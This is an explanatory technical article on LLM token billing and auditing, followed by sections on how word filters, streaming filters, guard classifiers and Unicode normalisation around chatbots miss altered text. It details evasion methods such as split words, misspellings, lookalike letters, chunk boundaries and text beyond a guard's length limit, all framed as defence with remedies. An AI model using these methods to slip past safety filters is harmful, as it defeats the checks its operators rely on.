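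### Why paying per token rewards over-reporting

The incentive follows from a simple model of the transaction. The provider sees the whole generation process, while the user sees only what the provider chooses to report. If p is the price of a token and c is the cost of generating one, then

profit = p × reported tokens − c × generated tokens.

If the toy model generates *lowest* as [low, est] and the provider reports six single-letter tokens, the provider's revenue triples while its cost stays the same. Economists call this moral hazard, because one party can profit from an action the other can't observe.

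Cheating would be harder if the provider had to reveal how likely the model was to choose each token, because a report full of improbable fragments would look suspicious. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that finding the most profitable report that still looks plausible is a computationally hard problem. But the paper also describes a shortcut that finds plausible reports that are profitable, though not necessarily the most profitable, and running it costs less than the extra revenue it brings in.

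None of this is evidence that any provider over-reports. The formula leaves out what a provider would lose if caught, which could be very large for a company that depends on business customers. The studies of misreporting described here used simulated dishonest providers, so they show what a provider could do and how well an audit might detect it.

### Honest bills also vary

If a customer recounts the tokens in an answer and gets a different number from the one billed, that doesn't prove the provider misreported the count, because a model can produce the same text from different token sequences. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent identical requests to several models 100 times each and looked for answers with the same text but different token counts. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B produced two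 identical German translations of a sentence about a Brazilian river, but one took 26 tokens and the other 28, which makes the second 7.7% more expensive.

Identical answers from commercial models also varied in price. When the same German answer came with different token counts, the longest version cost up to 15% more than the shortest. In Turkish and Swahili, one of OpenAI's models gave identical answers at different prices for at least 7% of the prompts. The differences don't reliably cancel out in a long answer, because a model that has split a word in an unusual way tends to split it the same way again.

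Chatzi and colleagues propose a fix called canonical generation, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would make the sequence noncanonical. In their tests, it was about as fast and as accurate as ordinary generation. It would also make bills easier to check, since a customer with the right tokeniser could work out the exact token count of any visible text.

### Charging by the character

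*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* argues for removing the incentive instead, by charging for characters. The reasoning works with the toy vocabulary. If the token *low* costs less than *l*, *o* and *w* together, the provider gains by reporting three letters. If it costs more, the provider gains by reporting letters as *low*. Only one price leaves nothing to gain:

price(low) = price(l) + price(o) + price(w).

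If the provider charges the same price for every character, *low* costs three times as much as *l*, and *lowest* costs the same however it is tokenised. To keep its average revenue unchanged, the provider can divide its old price per token by its average number of characters per token. At $25 per million tokens and four characters per token, the new price is $6.25 per million characters.

The effect depends on the language. CLEAR's test sentence has about 69 characters and 13 tokens in English, and about 46 characters and 78 tokens in Amharic. The table shows what a million copies of it would cost as output, with the other prices set so that the English bill stays the same.

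| Pricing | English | Amharic | Revenue per million Amharic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 per million tokens | $325 | $1,950 | $25.00 |
| Same price for every character | $325 | $217 | $2.78 |
| Same price for every byte | $325 | at most $650 | at most $8.33 |

Under character pricing, the Amharic writer pays a third less than the English writer, although the answer takes six times as much computation. The provider loses money on every Amharic answer if generating a million tokens costs it more than $2.78. It might then raise prices for everyone or stop promoting the service in Amharic. A rival that still charged by the token could attract the English-speaking customers who were covering the loss.

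Charging by the byte narrows the gap and is just as hard to manipulate, because the text fixes the number of bytes. A provider could also set a higher price for Ethiopic characters than for Latin ones. To match token pricing, it would have to charge about $42 per million Amharic characters, nine times the English price. That would bring back the token premium, but as a published price that customers could check.

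Under character pricing, a new tokeniser would also no longer raise the bill for the same answer, and the provider would bear the extra cost when a model splits words into more tokens than necessary. The provider could still earn more by making answers longer, and customers still couldn't check the character count of text they never see.

### Testing reports of visible text

For visible answers, an auditor can compare what the provider reports with what the model would normally produce. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test that allows for honest variation. The auditor sends a prompt, receives an answer with its reported tokens, and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it takes on average to write that exact text. The difference between the reported number and the estimate is E.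 A running score M starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new M = old M × (1 + λE).

λ controls how much each answer affects M. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average and M does not tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider if M passes 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening to an honest provider. In the experiments, λ was 0.07 for the Llama model. If every answer had exactly three extra tokens, M would grow by 21% with each answer and pass 20 at the sixteenth. With one extra token per answer, M would take 45 answers to pass 20.

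Real answers are noisier, but the experimental results were close to this. The test took at most about 70 answers to catch simulated providers that split one to three tokens per answer. It never flagged a simulated honest provider in 150 audits of each of three models. It can also use tokens that customers saved earlier, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

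The main obstacle is that the auditor needs the model's probabilities. These are available for open models, but getting them for closed ones would require the provider's cooperation or a regulator's order. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record for one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 326 were the answer and 2,624 (89%) were reasoning that the customer could not see. The customer could recount the answer, but even a 15% error in that count would change the output total by less than 2%.

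*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate this part of the bill. In naive inflation, the provider reports more tokens than the model generated. In adaptive inflation, it pads the reasoning with low-effort or irrelevant text, so the reported count matches text that exists.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to detect both overreported token counts and padding tokens without revealing the reasoning in full. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then combines fingerprints of all the tokens into one short code and gives it to an auditor, which commits the provider to a particular reasoning text and its length. The auditor requests a random selection of tokens and embeddings, checks them against the code, and uses two small neural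 networks to judge whether the tokens fit their block and the block fits the answer.

Honest reasoning sometimes looks irrelevant because it includes ideas that lead nowhere. The two networks wrongly flagged 17% and 12% of honest samples. CoIn combines several such checks to reach a verdict. If it still rejects an honest answer, the provider has to show the original reasoning to clear itself. The audit also leaks some information. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct reasoning from what the auditor receives, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

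Wang, Sun and colleagues built PALACE, a system that needs no data from the provider about the request in dispute. It trains a small model on examples the provider has released to estimate the amount of reasoning from the prompt and the answer. In one version, estimates for single requests had an average error of 18% on general questions and 48% on programming. The errors partly cancel over many requests, so the totals were off by 5% and 8%. The tests used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related open model, because the true lengths must be known to measure the error.

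| Audit | What the provider must reveal | Measured result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | reported tokens and the model's probabilities | caught one to three extra tokens per answer within about 70 answers | anything in hidden reasoning |
| CoIn | a commitment to all the reasoning, under 40% of block embeddings and under 4% of tokens | caught 94.7% of cases with three fake tokens for every real one, but 40.1% when 10% were fake | small amounts of padding, and relevant text that the model didn't write for this request |
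| PALACE | sample prompts with full reasoning and answers | 58% to 88% of estimates within a third of the true count, depending on the subject | overcharging within the margin of error |

PALACE's margin is wide. Even if it estimated the 2,624 hidden tokens exactly, a report of 3,400 would be within a third of the estimate. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all three audits can accept heavily inflated counts because the provider controls the evidence they examine.

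### Receipts, trusted hardware and proofs

Stronger checks tie the token count to the model's computation. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it ran. Hoque and colleagues point out that if such hardware only counts tokens, it can verify the count for visible text but can't show that hidden text came from the model. To show that, the hardware has to sign a statement covering the model's whole run, or the provider has to supply a cryptographic proof of the run. Customers who rely on the hardware would also have to trust its manufacturer.

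*Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) similarly notes that commitments like CoIn's support a later audit but don't prove that the provider ran the model faithfully. Such proofs have traditionally been slow. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents a proof-based audit that works with existing model-serving software and adds little proving overhead.

Many applications also buy through a broker, a service that passes each call to one of several providers. A broker could charge for one call twice and leave out another, and every receipt on the bill would still be genuine. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called TokenProv. The broker and the provider both sign a record when the provider accepts a call, and an auditor matches these records to the receipts one to one.

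TokenProv with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and kept throughput to at least 94% of normal. A signature shows who reported a number but not that the number is right, so the full system also needs trusted hardware or proofs. Du and colleagues let providers postpone the proofs until someone asks for an audit. Postponing them cut the processing done while the user waits from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds in a test with eight calls. An auditor can still check only calls for which someone kept a record.

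### What a customer can check today

The input is the easiest part of a bill to check, because the customer can recount it with the provider's tokeniser and should get the same number, apart from the tokens that the provider adds. If the tokeniser isn't public, the customer has to use the provider's counting endpoint, so both counts come from the provider.

The same tools work for visible answers. If an endpoint counts only input, the customer can submit the answer as a message and subtract the count for a very short message, as Playcode did. Comparing totals over hundreds of answers in one language is better than disputing a single answer. If the billed totals are persistently higher, the customer has reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but the excess could also come from a model that splits words unusually often.

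For hidden reasoning, the best available evidence is a good log. For every request, the application should save:

- the request's identifier, the time and the exact model version;
- the input, cached, output and reasoning counts from the usage field;
- the maximum output, the reasoning setting and the reason the model stopped;
- the time until the answer began and the time until it ended.

Adding up the token counts in the log and multiplying by the listed prices should reproduce the invoice. This check catches duplicate charges, forgotten retries and wrong prices, but not a false usage field, because the log and the invoice would contain the same false number.

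The times give a rough check on that field. If a model streams its visible answer at 100 tokens a second, 2,624 reasoning tokens should take about 26 seconds. A customer who waited only three seconds would have reason to ask about the count, though the provider may generate reasoning faster than the visible answer or run parts of it in parallel. If the maximum output setting includes reasoning tokens, it also limits the possible overcharge, since a provider can't credibly bill for more tokens than the customer allowed.

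Customers can also compare providers by results instead of list prices:

cost per finished task = total spending on all attempts ÷ number of acceptable results.

If a model costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs 8 cents. A model that costs 6 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 6.7 cents per finished task. Customers can make this comparison without token counts, so it accounts for differences in tokenisers, long answers, hidden reasoning and any misreporting.

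## Why word filters miss text the model can read

Like many length caps, word filters work in characters, while the model infers meaning from whatever tokens it receives.

Suppose a shop's lawyers don't want its chatbot to promise the lowest prices. A developer adds *lowest* to a word filter, which then blocks any message containing those six letters in a row. A message with *lo west* gets through, although a person would read it as a typo and the model can usually work out what it means. So does "Nobody sells it for less", which makes the same promise. But the filter blocks advice about the slowest setting on a food mixer, because *slowest* contains *lowest*.

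### How well models cope with broken tokens

A filter's misses would matter less if the model couldn't understand the altered text either. *Broken Tokens?* tested something close to this on three open models, using 20 benchmarks. The researchers left the text of each question unchanged but fed it to the model as noncanonical tokens, either by splitting the canonical tokens at random into smaller ones or by using one token per character. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

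| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. When text was split into one token per character, Qwen's score on a broad set of exam questions fell only from 71.7% to 64.4%, but OLMo's score on easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. Models that scored higher with normal tokenisation kept a larger share of their scores.

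The researchers think the models treat broken tokens as misspellings. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 92% of the words it received in broken tokens. When the researchers showed it a misspelled word next to the correctly spelled word in broken tokens and asked which one had the mistake, it chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models that had not been trained to follow instructions recognised the words almost as well, but they misspelled words in their answers, as if the prompt had contained spelling mistakes for them to copy. One began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction training fixes this, apparently because it separates the user's turn from the answer. When the researchers trained a small model without the markers that separate the two, the share of common English words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%.

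Splitting text differently can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokeniser groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models tolerate noncanonical tokenisation less well outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Random splits lowered scores by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. With one token per character, the losses were 41%, 16% and 21%. Scores fell more in languages that need more tokens per word. Longer input doesn't explain most of the loss, which largely remained when the noncanonical sequence was within 5% of the normal length.

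Ghosh and Jyothi recommend extra training on several tokenisations of the same text, but their figures only partly support this. The training raised accuracy on science questions for every kind of tokenisation, but the relative loss from random splits barely changed, from 8.5% before training to 8.6% after the best-scoring version. Increasing model size helped more, with the loss on a question-answering test falling from 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

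These tests are indirect evidence about filters, since a string filter would have matched every listed word in them. Someone who splits or misspells a word changes the characters as well as the tokens. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested that more directly on 18 models by adding realistic typing errors, and found noticeable performance losses in both small and large ones. In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, paultendo reports that two frontier models understood documents altered with lookalike letters, which an ordinary text search would miss.

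The models in the first two studies are also far smaller than current commercial ones, which probably cope better. Developers should therefore assume that the model can read anything a person can. It may sometimes fail in languages that its vocabulary covers poorly, but that isn't a reliable defence.

### String matching

Four kinds of change make a listed word invisible to an exact search.

| Change | What a reader sees | What the filter compares | What the model receives |
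|---|---|---|---|
| Split word | the word with a gap or hyphen | two shorter strings | tokens for the separate parts |
| Misspelling | the word with a slip in it | a different string | usually more and shorter tokens |
| Lookalike letter | the normal word | a string with a different code point | usually more tokens, often single bytes |
| Invisible character | the normal word | a string with an extra code point | parts of the word, with something between them |

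The toy tokeniser encodes *lowest* as [low, est] but the misspelling *lowset* as [low, s, e, t], because it never learned to join s and e in that order. The model has to infer the intended word from the pieces and the words around them.

All four changes also happen by accident. Text copied from a PDF often keeps the hyphens from line endings, and web pages may contain soft hyphens, which are invisible unless the browser breaks a word there. People who switch between Latin and Cyrillic keyboards sometimes type a letter from the wrong one. So when a filter misses a word, the writer may not have been trying to evade it, and a check for unusual characters will flag some honest users.

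Adding every variant to the list is impractical. *Lowest* has five gaps between its letters, and each may or may not contain a space, which gives 32 spellings. If each of the six letters also had one lookalike, there would be 32 × 64 = 2,048. Rewriting the incoming text into a standard form before comparing it is much easier, although this doesn't correct misspellings or catch paraphrases such as "Nobody sells it for less".

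### Banned token numbers

Some interfaces let a developer influence the model's choice of tokens directly. Before each choice, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. OpenAI's logit_bias setting lets the developer raise or lower any token's score by up to 100. A bias of −100 makes the model very unlikely to choose that token.

In the toy vocabulary, a bias of −100 on both *low* and *est* would block *lowest*, but it would also stop the model from writing *low* or *newest* using their usual tokens. vLLM, a widely used open program for running models, can ban the sequence instead. If the model has just written *low*, vLLM blocks *est* as the next token but leaves both tokens available elsewhere.

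This ban covers only one of the nine token sequences that decode to *lowest*. The model can still write [low, es, t] or [lo, w, est]. vLLM compares exact token numbers, so *lo* followed by *w* doesn't match *low*.

Models rarely produce non-canonical token sequences when the canonical one is available, but banning a canonical token makes them more likely. Suppose that after *low*, a model gives *est* a probability of 90% and *es* a probability of 1%. Blocking *est* leaves 10% for all the other tokens, and the software scales that up to 100%. The probability of *es* rises from 1% to 10%.

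The ban also prevents the normal tokenisation of *slowest*, which isn't on the list. The toy tokeniser encodes *slowest* as [s, low, est], and vLLM blocks *est* after checking only that the previous token is *low*.

A word can have several forms, depending on its capitals and whether a space precedes it. *time*, *Time* and *TIME* can each have one form with a leading space and one without, and some of these may take several tokens. vLLM encodes each banned word with and without a leading space, but it doesn't add versions with capitals. It also drops the version with a space if the two differ in token count. If a word takes two tokens at the start of a text but only one after a space, the ban therefore misses the form used mid-sentence. The developer can ban that single token through logit_bias, which vLLM also supports.

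Token numbers also go out of date. A forum post, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, pointed out that OpenAI's instructions listed 2435 and 640 for the two forms of *time*. Those numbers came from GPT-3's tokeniser, while GPT-4's were 1712 and 892. With the old numbers, GPT-4 would have avoided two unrelated tokens and still used *time*. OpenAI's current instructions use code to look up the numbers.

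Token bans work best for adjusting style. One of OpenAI's examples discourages *pot* in a sentence about making soup, so that the model might write *saucepan* instead. Decoding the output and searching the text is a safer way to keep a word from reaching users, because all nine token sequences for *lowest* produce the same six letters.

### Streamed output

Searching the decoded text is harder if the application shows an answer while the model is still writing it, because the answer arrives in chunks and a listed word can be split between two of them. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) shows an answer cut into chunks of at least three characters, in which *Agent* arrives as *Age* and *nt*. If the toy model sends one token at a time, *lowest* arrives as *low* and *est*, and neither chunk contains the listed word.

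A filter that checks each chunk separately can miss a word split across two chunks. Larger chunks make such splits less likely but don't prevent them. The probability that a word of L characters is split is about (L − 1) ÷ chunk length, as long as the chunk is at least as long as the word. For *lowest* and chunks of 50 characters, that is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* warns that dangerous code in web pages can also be split across chunks, and recommends checking the combined text.

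The remedy is to join the chunks and always hold back the last L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest listed term. An unfinished term can have at most L − 1 characters, so none of it can go out before the filter has seen the whole term. For *lowest*, the filter holds back five characters:

| Chunk arrives | New text sent to the user | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| "We have the " | "We have" | " the " |
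| "low" | " th" | "e low" |
| "est prices" | none, because the filter finds *lowest* | the rest of the answer |

Holding back four characters would have been enough here, but if the chunks had been *lowes* and *t*, the filter would have sent the *l* before the word was complete.

Holding back characters so the filter can check them adds very little delay. A model that writes 100 tokens a second at four characters per token produces 400 characters a second, so holding back five characters adds about 13 milliseconds. If the longest filtered term has 40 characters, holding back 39 adds about a tenth of a second. The delay doesn't build up over a long answer, and the filter sends the held characters when the answer ends.

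vLLM uses this rule for stop strings, which end an answer as soon as the model writes them. It finds the longest stop string, subtracts one and holds back that many characters. TanStack, a library for web applications, holds back 50 characters by default and also offers a faster mode that checks each chunk separately. Its documentation warns that the faster mode can miss patterns that cross a boundary.

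The rule changes for other kinds of matching. A filter that matches only whole words has to hold back L characters instead of L − 1, because the character after *lowest* could be a space or the *o* of *Lowestoft*, a town in eastern England. A filter that ignores spaces has to count only letters, because any number of spaces could separate them.

Secrets such as access keys need a different approach because they vary in length. Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a design record for an add-on to the website software TYPO3, describes a filter that recognises a key by its opening characters and a minimum length. The filter holds back 128 bytes of text, which is a delay of about a third of a second at 400 characters a second. Each time a chunk arrives, it searches the original text again rather than the masked text, because once the start of a key is masked, the rest no longer matches the pattern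 and would go out unmasked.

The first version of this design stopped masking after 50 kilobytes, so a secret later in a long answer would have leaked. Netresearch replaced that rule a day later. A key can still leak in part if its identifying opening is longer than the 128 bytes. The filter can't enforce a rule that forbids an entire answer, because the user has already received the beginning by the time the filter finds the problem. It records such cases after the answer ends. An application that needs to block the whole answer has to wait for the complete text.

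Checks that judge meaning need more context, so they cause longer delays. By default, AWS's service scans one or more chunks before sending them on, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens where context matters, and says 128-token chunks are quicker but more likely to miss a problem that crosses a boundary. At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 1.3 seconds for the first 128 tokens and 2.6 seconds for the first 256.

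### Innocent words that contain listed ones

In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Programmers have called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem ever since. The shop's filter would do the same to customers in Lowestoft if it ignored capitals.

Short words cause the most trouble because they appear inside many others. In February 2018, Google tried to remove weapons from its shopping search and also blocked glue guns, the band Guns N' Roses and Burgundy wine. Replacing a listed word can be worse than blocking it. In 2001, Yahoo's email service changed *eval*, a programming command, to *review* to stop harmful scripts from running, which also changed *medieval* to *medireview* in people's emails.

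Tolerating misspellings causes similar errors. If the shop also lists *best* and lets one letter differ, the filter will match *rest*, *test*, *west*, *belt* and *beat*.

Whole-word matching prevents many of these mistakes. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot service, gives the example of *crypto*. The service's filter ignores capitals and punctuation but matches only whole words, so it matches *CRYPTO* and *crypto!* but not *cryptography* or *encrypt*.

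Word filters work less well in languages that don't put spaces between words. In July 2011, after rumours that the politician Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese search services blocked his surname. The same character means "river", so searches for the Yangtze failed too.

A whole word can also have an innocent meaning, and a filter may most often block the people with the best reasons to use it. In 2024, Facebook deactivated the page of CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, because its filters associated "CP" with child abuse images. The page stayed down for a year. In 2003, British members of parliament found that a new spam filter was blocking emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which they were debating.

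The usual fix is a list of exceptions. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne added its name to one in 2008, after the filter on its free wireless service blocked searches for the town. An exception should apply only to the listed word, not to the whole message. A shop's filter that allows "Lowestoft" should still block "Our Lowestoft shop has the lowest prices" if the shop doesn't want to promise the lowest prices.

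### Misses and false alarms compared

The table shows the results of three ways of matching *lowest* in ten short texts. Exact matching looks for the lower-case string *lowest* anywhere in the text. Whole-word matching ignores case and punctuation, but the word has to stand alone. Loose matching ignores case, deletes everything except letters and then looks for the string anywhere in what remains.

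| Text | Should the filter block it? | Exact | Whole-word | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lowest prices | yes | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Lowest prices in town | yes | misses | blocks | blocks |
| the lo west prices | yes | misses | misses | blocks |
| the lowset prices | yes | misses | misses | misses |
| *lowest* with a lookalike *o* | yes | misses | misses | misses |
| Nobody sells it for less | yes | misses | misses | misses |
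| the slowest setting | no | false alarm | allows | false alarm |
| our shop in Lowestoft | no | allows | allows | false alarm |
| a low estimate of the cost | no | allows | allows | false alarm |
| on the lowest shelf | no | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| **Total** | | 5 misses, 2 false alarms | 4 misses, 1 false alarm | 3 misses, 4 false alarms |

In this small set, whole-word matching catches more promises than exact matching and blocks fewer innocent texts. Loose matching catches one more promise but blocks three more innocent texts. One of them is "a low estimate", which becomes *alowestimate* when the filter removes the spaces.

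Loose matching looks worse in real traffic, where most messages are harmless. Suppose the chatbot writes 10,000 answers a day and 20 of them contain a forbidden promise. Even if a loose filter caught all 20, wrongly blocking 1% of the rest would stop about 100 harmless answers, so five out of six blocked answers would be mistakes. The shop would still pay for the tokens in each wrongly blocked answer, and would pay again when the customer repeats the question.

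None of the three methods can distinguish the last text in the table, "on the lowest shelf", from "the lowest prices", because both contain the listed word in its normal spelling. Changing the matching rule would help only if the new rule also checked the surrounding words.

### What word filters are good for

Word filters are fast, cheap to run and predictable, and anyone can find out why they blocked something. They work best when the exact characters matter. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* suggests exact-match filters for profanity and for the names of competitors or products.

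Word filters are even better at catching secrets that the application already knows. An access key of 40 random characters will practically never appear in an answer by chance, so a match is almost certainly a leak. The filter will miss the key if a user persuades the model to write it with spaces or spell it out in words, and the user can then easily put it back together. It is much safer to keep keys out of the model's input and use the filter to catch mistakes.

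Identifiers with a fixed format are also suitable. The example in TanStack's code finds US social security numbers by looking for groups of three, two and four digits separated by hyphens. It would miss a number without hyphens and wrongly match a part number in the same format, but the developer can test for both in advance.

A filter can also record matches without blocking anything, an option *Denied words* includes. Running a new list this way for a week or two shows how many innocent messages it would have blocked. After that, a sudden rise in matches may be worth investigating, although the log won't include anything the filter missed.

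Rules about meaning need a different check from a word filter. AWS offers separate filters for forbidden topics and sensitive information alongside its word lists. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) call filtering by words alone fragile and recommend combining it with normalisation, detection based on meaning, more robust models and controls on what the application does with the output.

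Controls on actions are often the easiest of these to get right. If the shop's chatbot can apply discounts, the program that processes them can reject any discount over 10%, however the customer or the model worded the request.

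## Guard classifiers, text normalisation and tokenisation checks

Developers train a guard classifier on whole messages, so it can flag "Nobody sells it for less", which no list of forbidden words would catch. But its tokeniser often differs from the main model's, and it usually accepts far less text at once. The guard may therefore approve a message after splitting it into different tokens than the main model does, or after processing only the beginning.

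### Different pieces

Suppose the shop's guard uses WordPiece, and its small vocabulary has *low* but no pieces that cover the rest of the misspelling *lowset*. WordPiece then replaces the whole word with an unknown token. The toy BPE model still receives [low, s, e, t] and has a fair chance of working out the word, while the guard classifies the sentence without it.

Real vocabularies contain single letters, so a misspelled English word usually breaks into short pieces rather than disappearing completely. A small classifier has probably learned less about these pieces than a large model has.

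Researchers who tested nine guard classifiers in June 2025 found that small spelling changes misled the WordPiece models most, the BPE models less and the Unigram models not at all. They proposed putting a Unigram tokeniser in front of the guard's own. The Unigram tokeniser splits the text, and the guard receives the pieces as tokens from its own vocabulary, without being retrained. This lowered the average success rate of the altered texts from 33.09% to 12.63%.

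About one altered text in eight still got through. The defence also gives the guard noncanonical tokens, which were rare or absent in its training data, so a developer should measure the guard's accuracy on ordinary messages before and after adding the defence. Switching to a guard that uses Unigram avoids that problem, but the same researchers cite other weaknesses in such guards.

Developers can usually tell which tokenisation method a guard uses from the model it is based on. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses BPE, and DeBERTa-v3 uses Unigram.

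Prompt Guard 2, Meta's free guard built on DeBERTa models, looks for messages that try to override a developer's instructions. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the guard has a modified tokeniser that resists fragmented tokens and inserted spaces. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless English prompts, it catches 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for the first version. Meta credits the improvement to a new training objective, so these figures don't show how much the tokeniser helped. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation still recommended this version and mentioned no successor.

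Some software repairs the text before it reaches the guard. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* describes a function that removes spaces that split larger tokens. This could turn *lo west* back into *lowest*, but it could also join words that belong apart, as the loose word filter did with "a low estimate".

### Less text

Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time. At four characters per token, that is about 2,000 characters of English, or a quarter of an 8,000-character message. In a language that takes as many tokens as CLEAR's Amharic sentence did, the limit is about 300 characters. If the software cuts off text beyond the limit without an error, the guard can approve a message after processing only the beginning, and the model then receives all of it.

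Meta advises developers to split long prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. A phrase that crosses a boundary can still escape, because neither segment contains all of it. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a gateway component, describes overlapping segments of 32 to 512 tokens that avoid this. If neighbouring segments share 64 tokens, every phrase of up to 65 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. The number of segments is

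segments = 1 + (N − W) ÷ (W − O), with the division rounded up,

where N is the length of the text in tokens, W is the length of a segment and O is the overlap. An 8,000-token document with 512-token segments and an overlap of 64 needs 18 segments. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per segment on a data-centre processor, so checking them one after another would take about 1.7 seconds. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 would take about a third of a second, but it catches only 88.7% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

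Each segment is also another chance for a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and the errors are independent, it will flag 16.5% of harmless 18-segment documents (1 − 0.99^18). The real figure is probably lower, because segments of one document tend to resemble each other, but a threshold chosen for short messages may still be too strict for long documents. Overlapping the segments also doesn't help when the meaning depends on two passages several pages apart, because the guard never receives them together.

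### What NFKC repairs and damages

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), NFC merges only characters that should always look and behave the same, like the two ways of storing é. NFKC also merges variants that may look different, and the difference sometimes matters.

| Original | After NFKC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *lowest* in full-width letters | *lowest* | the word filter can match it |
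| *office* with *ffi* as a single character | *office* | a search can find it |
| a non-breaking space | an ordinary space | phrases match again |
| 10⁹ | 109 | a billion becomes one hundred and nine |
| 5¼ | 51⁄4 | five and a quarter becomes fifty-one quarters |
| ℍ | H | a mathematical symbol becomes a plain letter |

The last three rows show why the Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The consortium compares NFKC to changing all letters to upper or lower case, which is useful for comparing texts but loses information. Its FAQ suggests NFKC for loose matching. A chatbot that answers questions about mortgage rates or physics homework shouldn't send its model only the NFKC version of a question.

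NFC is much safer, and most text is already in that form, so conversion is usually just a quick check. Components that use different versions of Unicode will also nearly always agree, because all versions from 4.1 onwards normalise text identically, provided they include all its characters.

Neither form changes basic English characters, so *lo west* and *lowset* stay as they are. They also don't convert letters from one alphabet into another, so a Cyrillic *о* in *lowest* is still Cyrillic after NFKC, and the word filter still misses the word.

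### Lookalike letters

For letters from different alphabets, the consortium publishes a table that maps each character to a prototype, a standard character or group of characters that it resembles. It has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) explains how to use it. A program converts each string into a "skeleton" and treats two strings as lookalikes if their skeletons are identical. For text that runs from left to right, the conversion has four steps:

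1. Separate letters from their accents.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Separate letters from accents again, in case the replacements introduced new combinations.

(For Arabic, Hebrew and other right-to-left text, the program first puts the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen. The consortium issued a new edition in August 2026. Its *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) listed only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text.)

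*Lowest* written with a Cyrillic *о* has the same skeleton as the ordinary word, so the shop's filter can now match it. In the earlier test with ten short texts, whole-word matching would then miss three promises instead of four. The split word, the misspelling and the paraphrase would still get through.

Some different words also have the same skeleton. The table maps *m* to *rn* because they look alike in many fonts, so *modem* and *modern* both become *rnodern*. A filter with *modem* on its list would therefore block *modern*. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo describes a project that drops this mapping to reduce false alarms. The project also makes skeletons before converting text to lower case, because converting first loses information. For example, a capital *I* looks like a small *l*, but a small *i* does not.

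The problem is worse in languages that use the Cyrillic alphabet. The Russian word *сор*, which means "litter", has the same skeleton as the English word *cop*. The consortium warns that checks for lookalikes in other alphabets are likely to flag many legitimate strings. It designed the checks for identifiers such as usernames and domain names, where a mistaken warning is a minor problem but lookalike names can do real harm.

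A narrower test flags words that mix alphabets, such as *lowest* with one Cyrillic letter, but not normal Russian words. The consortium's version treats the scripts used together in Japanese as one writing system. The test misses words made entirely of lookalikes, such as *scope* in Cyrillic letters. It also flags some legitimate text, because people attach Russian endings to English product names and scientists put Greek letters in chemical names.

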